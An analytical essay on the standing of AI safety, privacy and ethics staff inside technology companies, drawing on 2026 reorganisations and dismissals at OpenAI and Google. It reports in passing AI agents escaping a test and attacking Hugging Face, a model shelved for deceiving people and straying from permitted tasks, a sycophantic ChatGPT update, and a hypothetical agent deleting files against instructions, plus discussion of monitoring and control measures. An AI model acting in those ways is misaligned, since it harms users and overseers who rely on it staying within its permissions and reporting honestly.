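In November 2026 the board of the chipmaker Nvidia opened an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted the chief executive, Jensen Huang. The company had neither a board chair nor a compliance chief when the inquiry began, according to *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026).

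Huang then left the company and came back. Only days before his return, the chair had said the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). When Nvidia announced his return on November 23, it said that the investigation would continue and that it would hire a compliance chief who would report to the board's nominating and governance committee. A week later, while still considering candidates, Nvidia announced that the compliance chief would report to the chief executive and the board.

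Reporting to both is common. The inquiry concerns the chief executive personally, so a compliance chief already in the job might not have prevented or discovered anything. The earlier plan was still cleaner because it kept the person under investigation out of the reporting line. A governance adviser quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) says what matters most is who can hire and fire the compliance chief and set their pay. Nvidia's announcement doesn't specify this. A management professor in the same article suspects the post could give Huang more freedom by creating a facade of monitoring, much as Pernell and colleagues would fear.

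## How have privacy, AI ethics and AI safety staff fared inside technology companies?

Privacy officers are probably the closest precedent for AI safety staff. They too work among engineers and worry about harm to people outside the company, and in the United States they long had few precise rules to enforce. In *Managing Privacy* (1994), H. Jeff Smith described how executives at US companies let their handling of personal data drift until bad press or a threatened law scared them into writing a policy.

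By the late 2000s some companies had moved well beyond this. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. These officers talked to executives about customers' trust and what customers would expect the company to do with their data, and did not see following statutes as their main job. Talking about privacy this way let them comment on products that no statute covered. They had access to top management and put privacy work inside the business units, where it could change a design early.

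Privacy officers got some of their influence from outside pressure. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without having defined them in advance, so executives needed someone to predict what it would object to. State laws also required companies to tell customers about data breaches, and every breach in the news gave privacy officers an argument for more resources.

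In a 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. German privacy officers most resembled the American ones, while those in France and Spain spent more of their effort meeting the regulator's formal requirements.

Ari Waldman, another legal scholar, looked for the effects of all this among the people who build products. *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) draws on interviews with engineers, other technologists and lawyers. Waldman found that privacy barely affected design. Many engineers thought it meant either encrypting data or telling users what the company would collect. *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal documents, is harsher. Waldman argues that companies teach their staff to think of privacy as users' choice and control, and give them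 forms and assessments that fit this definition. Privacy staff who sincerely see themselves as advocates then spend their days helping products that collect a lot of data get through the process.

### How both accounts of privacy can be right

Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed the most admired people at the top of the privacy profession, while Waldman interviewed mainly people further down. Their accounts can both be true of the same company, where a privacy chief may report that the chief executive listens and every business unit has a privacy process, and an engineer may report that the process is a form with three questions. Neither set of interviews could show how many products changed, because the privacy chiefs were describing their own success and Waldman's interviewees may not have known about plans stopped before they reached an engineer.

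Making a business case for privacy may also be enough to narrow what a company means by it. Suppose the privacy chief of a fitness app persuades executives that users abandon apps they don't trust. The company pays for encryption, a clear consent screen and a plan for handling breaches. Then the advertising team proposes to use location data to identify users who visit addiction clinics, and to sell advertisers access to them as a group. Users have ticked the consent box, and the data is encrypted. The privacy chief's argument about losing users' trust is weak here, because hardly any users will ever find out.

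The formula from the earlier comparison shows how much this could matter. As before, the partner sees 80% of harmful projects and persuades leaders 60% of the time, while the outsider sees 40% and persuades leaders 40% of the time. Suppose 12 of 20 harmful designs would anger users if they went ahead, and users would never notice the other eight. The outsider objects to 90% of both kinds. The business-minded partner objects to 90% of the noticeable designs but only 10% of the hidden ones, because the other hidden designs don't look like privacy problems to them.

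| Invented example | Noticeable harms stopped (of 12) | Hidden harms stopped (of 8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 5.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Outsider | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The partner stops almost twice as many harmful designs overall as the outsider, as Bamberger and Mulligan's officers might have hoped, but only a third as many of the hidden ones that Waldman worries about.

European law gives some privacy officers formal protection. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has required many organizations to have a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and cannot be dismissed or penalized for doing it. The officer may not hold a second post that creates a conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management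 and audit, and so made decisions about personal data that the officer was supposed to check.

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks from new features. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. Automation may be sensible for minor changes, such as a button's color, but somebody has to recognize that an issue is new before a person will review it, and the questionnaire leaves much of that judgment to the product team.

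### Ethics staff and the next launch

AI ethics teams spread through large technology companies in the late 2010s, usually with less formal authority than privacy officers had. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Much of the work they heard about began only after outsiders had complained. It often depended on people who did it on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it under their companies' performance measures.

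Sanna Ali and colleagues explain in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) why such teams found it hard to become established. They interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into products, and found three obstacles:

- Teams organized their work around launching products, so an ethical concern showed up as a delay.
- Managers rewarded what they could measure, and nobody had a good number for harm avoided.
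- Companies kept reorganizing, so the ethics staff lost the colleagues who trusted them and knew how the systems worked.

As a result, people who raised concerns took considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups. The third obstacle, reorganization, is serious for anyone whose influence depends on being helpful. A safety researcher may spend two years becoming someone an engineering manager calls early, and a reorganization can abruptly end that. A right to see documents or approve a launch, however, can survive a change of manager.

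Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team. The team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven. The executive in charge of the reorganization told the team that its work was moving into individual product teams and that there was strong pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's latest models to customers fast. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI to set rules, but it lost the people who helped designers apply them.

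Later research suggests that ethics staff adapted. Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). The interviewees had little power over products, but they got further when they presented ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality control. A hiring tool that rejects too many older applicants, for example, becomes a defective product, which product teams know how to handle. As the paper's title suggests, concerns that are neither a legal risk nor a defect tend to be dropped. Privacy staff also gained influence while the concerns they could pursue narrowed, but here a single set of interviews documents both effects.

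The main change by 2025 was the addition of formal rules, which the earlier ethics teams mostly lacked. The largest AI developers had published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but outsiders still had trouble telling whether an employee could safely invoke these frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after journalists revealed that it had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it.

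### OpenAI moves safety closer to research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, recounts a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving as part of this change. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

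Researchers decide how to train a model months before it goes on sale. A merger that puts the safety team under the same executive should help the team hear about those decisions sooner and get computing power for its tests more easily. The danger is that Glaese alone now has to choose between a faster research program and a longer safety test. If Glaese chooses the faster program, the head of safety may have to go around a boss to contest the decision. None of this shows why OpenAI made the change. Heidecke's departure at the same time could be a cause of the merger, a protest against it, or a coincidence.

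In August, the Financial Times reported a second change at OpenAI, the disbanding of its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the reported change came at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the company described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public. A spokesperson then denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team, saying it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

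Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams took over particular risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree on whether a preparedness team still exists in any useful sense. Constantin thinks the important change is that no single team looks at all the risks together any longer. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. But Jain also has to run the rest of safety, and risks can interact. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and biology might worry someone who studies both results, while each specialist sees only a moderate score. Whether anyone would notice the combination depends on how often the specialists meet and who reads all the results, which an organization chart doesn't show.

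The link to the planned share sale is also easy to overinterpret. A company preparing to sell shares wants lower costs and fewer delays, but it also wants to avoid a disaster it would have to explain to investors.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They replied with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. The letter describes their work and their side of the dispute. METR, which appears in the table, is the independent nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

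| Employee | Safety work | Employee's account of the disputed conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning; technical contact for METR | Tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during an unprecedented investigation |
| Wang | Co-led the program that builds structured arguments for a system's safety | Clicked by accident on a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, to which she had access for recruiting, and reported it within minutes |
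| Balesni | Tested models for misaligned behavior; worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Removed sensitive details before sharing material outside, and checked with his managers |

OpenAI gave a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and did not say publicly what each person had done. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo.

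Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he thought OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter supports this inference about motive best for Korbak and Balesni, who both dealt with outsiders about subjects that could embarrass or constrain the company. It gives less support in the case of Wang, whose own account is about an inbox that the IT department failed to disconnect. OpenAI's version is also hard to check, because it hasn't published the policies or the evidence. No court has yet examined OpenAI's records, as one did with Bio-Rad's in Sanford Wadler's lawsuit.

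The dismissals may affect the remaining staff whatever the motive was. Korbak and colleagues write that former coworkers have become afraid to speak, and that everyone has to guess what is allowed if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired. They have an interest in saying so, but the worry about unclear rules is reasonable whichever account of the dismissals is true. A general counsel considering going outside the company can look up what Rule 1.13 permits, while Korbak had to rely on internal policies that, by his account, changed while he was doing the work.

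All three also had the kind of access that guardians want. Balesni says he discussed his work with directors and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. Korbak had helped write the company's safety strategy. Their standing got them into sensitive work, which gave them more secrets to mishandle, but it didn't protect them when the company decided they had done so.

The letter asks OpenAI to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. It also asks the company not to make models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. These requests don't depend on who is right about the dismissals.

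### Google moves responsibility away from the models

Google went in the opposite direction. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that the company would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to its global affairs organization, which runs lobbying and public policy, in early September. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users' minds, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email.

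Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of the work of the teams building Gemini, Google's main AI model. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. According to Shopifreaks, Google says that bringing its responsibility teams together will help them shape safety across its models and products.

Google had used nearly the reverse argument two years earlier. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams from Google's research division would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The two announcements show that a company can defend either arrangement by citing safety. They don't prove that Google reversed itself, because the teams involved may overlap only partly.

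The timing suggests a possible commercial motive. On August 5, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced leadership changes at DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Pichai. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several leading researchers had left for competitors. A new chief who has to ship a late model might welcome having 90 fewer people who can slow it down. But none of these reports shows that Kavukcuoglu was involved in the decision, and he may not have been.

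Google's Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, was part of the compliance office within global affairs. In early 2024 the team lost its leader and Google restructured it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

The two companies' changes create different risks, though critics have described both as a loss of independence. OpenAI's safety staff can see a lot, but they may not object to plans that their own boss favors. Google's responsibility staff have a boss who doesn't build models, so they should find it easier to object, if they learn of problems in time. They also now work alongside people whose job is to defend Google in public, and could become partners in that work. For example, a tester whose colleagues are preparing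 for a Senate hearing may start to think about how a finding will sound there.

### When a bad test result stops a launch

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they told it. The company withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation, reports that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

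This is the second obstacle in Ali and colleagues' study, and it arose at a company with far more safety staff than most. The testers had noticed the problem and raised it, but they lost because they had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers. OpenAI promised afterward to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good.

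Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

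This is the best recent evidence that a safety objection can constrain a company. The model was nearly ready, competitors were releasing theirs, and the decision became public. The decision came two months after the safety teams merged with research, so the merger had not left them powerless. Jain may have had more influence because the people who trained the model were in the same organization.

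It is unknown how much the safety staff had to fight for this result. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and a second incident would have brought lawsuits and regulators. A model that deceives its users and strays from its task is also a poor product. Business and safety interests therefore aligned, at least after July, so the case offers less evidence about what would happen if a model were popular, profitable and dangerous in a way that few customers would notice.

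OpenAI shelved the model because of a test result from one part of its safety organization. It then dismissed three people from another part over how they had handled information, within about a week of the news about the model. Management may welcome objections through official channels while wanting tight control over what information leaves the company. That could explain both decisions, so it would be too simple to conclude from either one that OpenAI listens to its safety staff or that it punishes them.

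### Who can block a release

Under companies' written policies, safety staff generally advise and executives decide. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

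At OpenAI, the real veto over releases belongs to a committee of directors. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but only observes the board of the business, which gives Kolter some distance from commercial decisions. The Associated Press asked Kolter that November whether the committee had ever stopped or altered a release, but Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. A veto can work even if no one uses it, because executives may withdraw a plan they expect the committee to reject, but outsiders can't distinguish this from a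 committee that never objects.

Anthropic gave one officer more formal power. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to jointly approve decisions on training and releasing models covered by the policy. They also had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints directors, before going ahead with a model that had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic had given the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is hard to pressure and understands the models, but he also has as much reason as anyone to want the company to succeed, which puts him in a similar position to a general counsel with a very large equity incentive.

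Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Kaplan told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. He may be right, but the change also weakens the officer's position. Safety employees who could once point to a promise the company had already made now have to persuade executives that a pause is worth the harm to the company, at the time when that harm would be greatest.

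Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 requires a response plan, approved by a "corporate governance body", when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability. The framework's examples of such bodies include DeepMind's own councils on safety and responsibility and a companywide council on trust and compliance. A model cannot go on general release until the appropriate body judges the written case for its safety adequate. These committees depend on the people who test the model and write that case, which is one reason it matters whether the testers who moved to global affairs can still see what the Gemini teams are doing.

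None of these documents lets an ordinary safety employee stop a launch, but California law gives such employees some protection when they escalate concerns. Under SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, staff who assess catastrophic risks may report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with authority to act, and large AI developers may not punish them for it. Developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports a monthly update, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law does not list independent evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, so an employee who takes a concern to one still depends on the employer's permission.

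## What does the record predict for AI safety staff who seek influence by being helpful?

Most safety staff at AI developers can only advise, so they depend on the people who build and launch models to include them and listen to them. They can try to earn this by being useful. Lawyers, compliance officers and risk managers have done so for decades, and their experience supports five predictions about safety staff who take the same approach. Nobody has properly tested these predictions inside an AI developer, and some have much better evidence than others.

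### Helpful staff hear about plans earlier

The record suggests that safety researchers who help product teams will probably learn of plans sooner than colleagues who keep their distance, and will get their way most often when safety also improves the product. At the two British banks, risk managers who built tools that others could use took part in critical work, while a group with equal formal influence went unnoticed. AI ethics staff made more progress when they could describe a harm as a product defect. The evidence on access is only moderately strong because it covers few companies and relies heavily on guardians' own accounts.

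The part about winning is nearly common sense, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is a striking example. This method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew out of safety research. Joe Rogero, in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against working at AI companies, calls it a major breakthrough for marketable chatbots. Product teams need little persuading to adopt safety work that also improves their product.

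A company could check the prediction by recording when each safety researcher first sees a plan. It could also compare how often product managers accept safety recommendations they would have wanted anyway with how often they accept those that only add delay or expense. The prediction is wrong if helpful researchers see plans no earlier than the others, or if managers accept the second kind of recommendation as often as the first.

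### Standards slip first where they are vague

Erosion should begin where nobody has defined what is unacceptable, and should be smallest where a named person has to sign off. This is the best supported of the five predictions. General counsel seem to restrain their colleagues most on work they must personally approve, such as executives' share trades. The forensic experts who favored their own side did so more when they used the scale that required more judgment.

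Many of AI developers' standards are vague. A company can set a limit on how often a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, but it will struggle to say how much flattery is too much. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that where an industry has no mature standard, its current practice becomes the baseline. Practices can then get worse across the industry without any one company looking careless. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, includes a remark about aiming to be "the second least" compliant company in AI safety.

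A company could test this prediction by looking at how its safety staff resolve borderline results. The prediction implies that staff will read more of them in favor of launching when there is neither a numerical limit nor a named approver than when there are both, for example 80% rather than half. Finding the same percentage in both situations would count against the prediction.

But signing off may protect less at an AI developer than it does under securities law. A general counsel who approves an illegal trade has broken a rule the company can't change, whereas a safety officer usually signs off under a policy the company wrote and can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

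### Stock pulls effort toward launches

Safety staff with a lot of stock will probably still run the tests that a release requires, but spend less time looking for problems nobody has asked about. The main evidence is that having a lawyer among a company's executives reduces fraud suits, but giving that lawyer a large stock package seems to cancel much of the reduction. That estimate is imprecise and nobody has repeated it for safety staff, so the prediction is fairly weak. Stock also rewards staff for preventing a disaster that would sink the share price, so the harms they neglect are likely to be slow or hard to trace to the company.

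*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, an essay by a researcher about to join a safety team, also warns that a financial stake in the company can make it harder to think objectively about risk, especially where employees can rarely sell their stock, as was then the case at OpenAI and Anthropic. Stock that employees receive in stages over several years may keep them in a job they would otherwise leave.

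Lucky hiring dates allow a decent test of whether stock affects how safety staff spend their time. Suppose two people take the same safety job six months apart, each with a $400,000 stock grant, and the company's value triples in between. The earlier hire's stock is now worth $1.2 million, but the two otherwise differ only by six months' seniority. If many such pairs split their time the same way between supporting launches and open-ended searching, the stock isn't having the predicted effect.

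### Wording softens before refusals stop

A safety team under pressure will probably start by describing its findings more gently and adjusting its limits, and only later raise fewer outright objections. Lawyers can help a plan along in many ways without ever withdrawing a "no", and companies that ended up misreporting their accounts often began with aggressive but plausible choices. The mechanism is therefore well supported, but the order is more of a guess because no study has measured when each change happened.

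A recent case shows how much wording can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was boosting the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The evaluator METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

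METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public version would not have known how close the call was. None of this shows that a safety employee softened anything to please a colleague, since the public sentence matched the central estimate and a lawyer or press officer may have chosen it.

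A company could look for softening by comparing the first drafts of its test reports with the final versions and listing every change to a safety limit with its date. Some limits should change because the first attempt was wrong, but changes are suspicious when they come just after a model fails and mostly loosen the limit. The prediction of softening is wrong if objections become rarer while wording and limits stay the same, or if teams without an upcoming launch soften their drafts just as much.

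### Objecting costs more without a license, a legal duty or a board

Safety staff will probably suffer more for objecting than lawyers do, because most have no professional license, no legal duty to cite and no regular access to directors. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on reasoning and a handful of cases. Sanford Wadler of Bio-Rad had all three protections and still lost his job. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in 2026 is harder to interpret, because the two sides dispute the reasons.

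Safety staff who object can lose influence without losing their jobs. Rogero expects companies to keep known whistleblowers away from sensitive research even where the law prevents firing them. Even a brave guardian can't stop risky projects they can no longer see. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from technological disasters, says that a good safety culture can make refusing more legitimate, but that authority, incentives and how the company makes decisions determine whether a refusal changes anything.

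One could test whether safety staff fare worse than lawyers after a serious objection by tracking both groups' promotions, transfers and departures for two years. If safety staff do as well as lawyers who raised similar concerns at the same company, the prediction is wrong. This comparison would miss people who kept quiet because they expected an objection to hurt their careers, so the company would also need an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had held back a concern.

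### An ambiguous result five days before a launch

Suppose a company has a rule against releasing a coding agent that oversteps its instructions in more than 1% of test tasks, for example by deleting files that the user told it to leave alone. Five days before the launch, the agent oversteps in 6 of 400 tasks, or 1.5%. But an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would have about a 21% chance of overstepping in at least 6 of 400 tasks. In two of the six cases, the user's instructions were also so vague that a reasonable person might excuse the agent.

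In one version of the story, the product lead writes the annual review of the safety researcher who ran the test. The researcher has worked with the team for months, so she could run the test before the launch. She rereads the six failures and decides not to count the two doubtful ones. That leaves 4 of 400, which is exactly 1%, and the rule forbids only rates above 1%. She reports that the agent is within the limit and recommends monitoring for unusual cases after launch.

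Each step is defensible, and she may not have thought about her annual review at all. But she reread only the failures, so the failure count could fall but not rise. If she had read the 394 passes as carefully, she might have found three that a strict reader would fail, bringing the total to 7 of 400.

A colleague may then suggest loosening the limit itself, since the previous model shipped at 1.2% and nothing went wrong. Barkett and colleagues describe the same reasoning before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas eroding the seals in the booster rockets, but the erosion seemed more acceptable after each flight that returned safely. By the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that launching was unsafe.

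Now suppose the same researcher, just as friendly with the product team, only advises. Someone who reports to a board committee approves releases, and the product lead has no part in either person's performance review. The researcher sends the approver the original figure, 6 failures in 400 tasks, with a note about the two doubtful cases. The approver asks a colleague who doesn't know the score to reread all the borderline cases, including those marked as passes, and asks the team to run another 1,600 tasks. If the agent's true failure rate is 1.5%, the full 2,000 tasks should produce about 30 failures. An agent with a true rate of 1% would produce at least that many only about one time in 50.

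The launch slips by a week. If the agent's true rate turns out to be 0.8%, the company has lost that week for nothing, and the product team will remember who sent the note. An approver who is blamed for accidents but not thanked for launches may also keep asking for more tests. The company can limit this by deciding beforehand how many test tasks will settle a close result.

Most of the protection comes from the approver seeing all six failures. If the researcher had reported only that the agent was within the limit, the approver would probably have signed. Barkett and colleagues would also require the company to answer safety objections in writing and to escalate them outside the chain of managers responsible for the launch. Here, the product lead would have to explain in writing why the two cases didn't count.

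Small choices like these can affect real evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a small survey of its staff. METR (2026), an outside organization, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary, and that the survey was poor evidence even without this error. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence. The miscount may well have been an honest mistake, but it favored Anthropic's conclusion.

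### Where safety staff differ from lawyers

Some of these predictions may fail because AI safety staff are not much like lawyers. Many took the job because they were already worried about AI, which should make them more willing to object than a lawyer who joined for the salary and the hours. But the same worry can also justify keeping quiet, since someone who believes their presence makes the company safer has a strong reason not to risk losing the job.

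People's convictions also affect whether they stay. *Reasons for and against* mentions that many safety-focused employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence in its leaders. Suppose a team has ten worried members and ten relaxed ones, and each year 30% of the worried and 10% of the relaxed leave. After three years with no new hires, the worried make up about a third of the team instead of half, so the team is more comfortable with risk even though nobody has changed their mind.

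Safety researchers may also have more bargaining power than lawyers. Few people understand the newest models, and reporters and politicians listen when a well-known researcher resigns. A general counsel who resigns usually has to keep the client's secrets. But this power belongs mainly to well-known researchers. The same essay says that far more people want safety jobs at leading companies than the companies can hire, so a junior researcher may be easy to replace.

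Safety staff also do work that the product needs. A contract lawyer helps sell software that somebody else wrote, while a safety researcher may train the model. This should bring safety researchers into the project from the start. It also makes partnership harder to give up, because a researcher who steps back from the product to judge it independently may lose the knowledge that made their judgment valuable.

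Safety staff have no settled standard to cite when they object. A general counsel can tell the chief executive that a payment is a bribe, and name the statute and the likely sentence. A safety researcher may have only an estimate that the chance of a serious accident is 3% instead of 1%, and a colleague with the same training can disagree in good faith. Some law on AI safety exists, but no long line of court cases shows what it requires, and no professional body would discipline a researcher for approving a dangerous model. Researchers who refuse to approve a model can therefore seem to be giving only a personal opinion.

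The lawyers' record probably understates the danger that vague standards pose for safety staff. It probably also overstates what the best-known researchers stand to lose by objecting, though it may be about right for the rest of the team.

### The argument over working from inside

Safety researchers disagree about whether to join these companies. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, makes a case for joining even a careless one. He imagines a company in a rush, where ten employees take seriously the risk of AI systems working against their developers but the leaders don't. The ten have so little influence that they can only try to be easier to tolerate than to fire. Their safety measures must therefore use little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and must not complicate anyone else's work. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially.

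A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost every useful safety measure interferes with other people's work, since even finding out what is going on means bothering people. The commenter expected the ten to get about 0.3% of the computing power, but conceded that they could probably monitor the company's internal use of its models by checking records afterward.

Shlegeris's plan mostly avoids the problem of erosion, because the ten mainly build things and seldom have to object. A monitor keeps working even if its builders change their opinion of the product team. But when the monitor catches a model misbehaving, somebody has to decide whether to switch the model off, and to affect that decision the ten need a kind of influence that they kept their jobs by not using.

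Rogero always advises people considering these jobs not to take them. He thinks commercial pressure distorts what employees think and say, and that most safety work inside the companies enables or excuses building ever more powerful models. An older essay, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, adds that people's judgment suffers when they work long hours with colleagues paid by the same company, and that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit and lobby.

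The worry about distortion has support from the experiments in which people came to believe the side they were assigned. *Organization Matters* reports that employees who attack their own company's models can pick up the biases of the developers they talk to. *Reasons for and against* predicts that newcomers' opinions will drift toward those of the people around them, perhaps without the newcomers noticing. It also points out that those people may be right, so a researcher who becomes less worried has not necessarily been corrupted.

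Rogero also doubts that insiders will be able to sound the alarm when it matters, because companies will restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and evidence that alarms an expert may not impress a politician. These are good reasons not to take a job mainly to blow the whistle one day, but weaker reasons to leave for someone who already has that access.

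But erosion alone doesn't justify "always no". Rogero's conclusion depends mostly on his belief that the companies are speeding toward a catastrophe that they don't know how to prevent. Anyone who shares that belief should refuse the job even if safety staff never lost their independence. Rogero also writes that the people who tried to steer the companies from inside have already failed because of the incentives, which looks too strong after September 2026. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed that, on safety grounds, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for this but argues that a private company should not make that decision. Even a regulator with that power would need people inside the companies who run honest tests.

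People who do join need some protection against drift in their own judgment. *Reasons for and against* suggests asking oneself often whether the work is still good for the world. This seems unlikely to help much, since people in the experiments stayed biased even when researchers paid them to be accurate. Staff would probably do better to write down, before starting, what would justify quitting, and give the note to a friend who works somewhere else.

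### Who checks the safety team?

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a more formal check based on the Three Lines Model, which is common in banks. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are mainly responsible for its risks. The second line helps them manage those risks and also challenges them, which fairly describes most AI safety teams. The third line is internal auditors, who stay out of daily operations and tell the board how far it can trust what the other two lines report.

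Schuett is concerned that people who want to release a model may play down a worrying result, "consciously or not". Internal auditors could attend discussions of test results and question convenient interpretations, such as those used to excuse two failures in the coding agent's test. They could also receive whistleblowers' reports and take them to the board, which would help staff who can't reach it themselves. He accepts that auditors will annoy people and cause delays, that senior managers may find informal ways to control them, and that few candidates know both auditing and AI.

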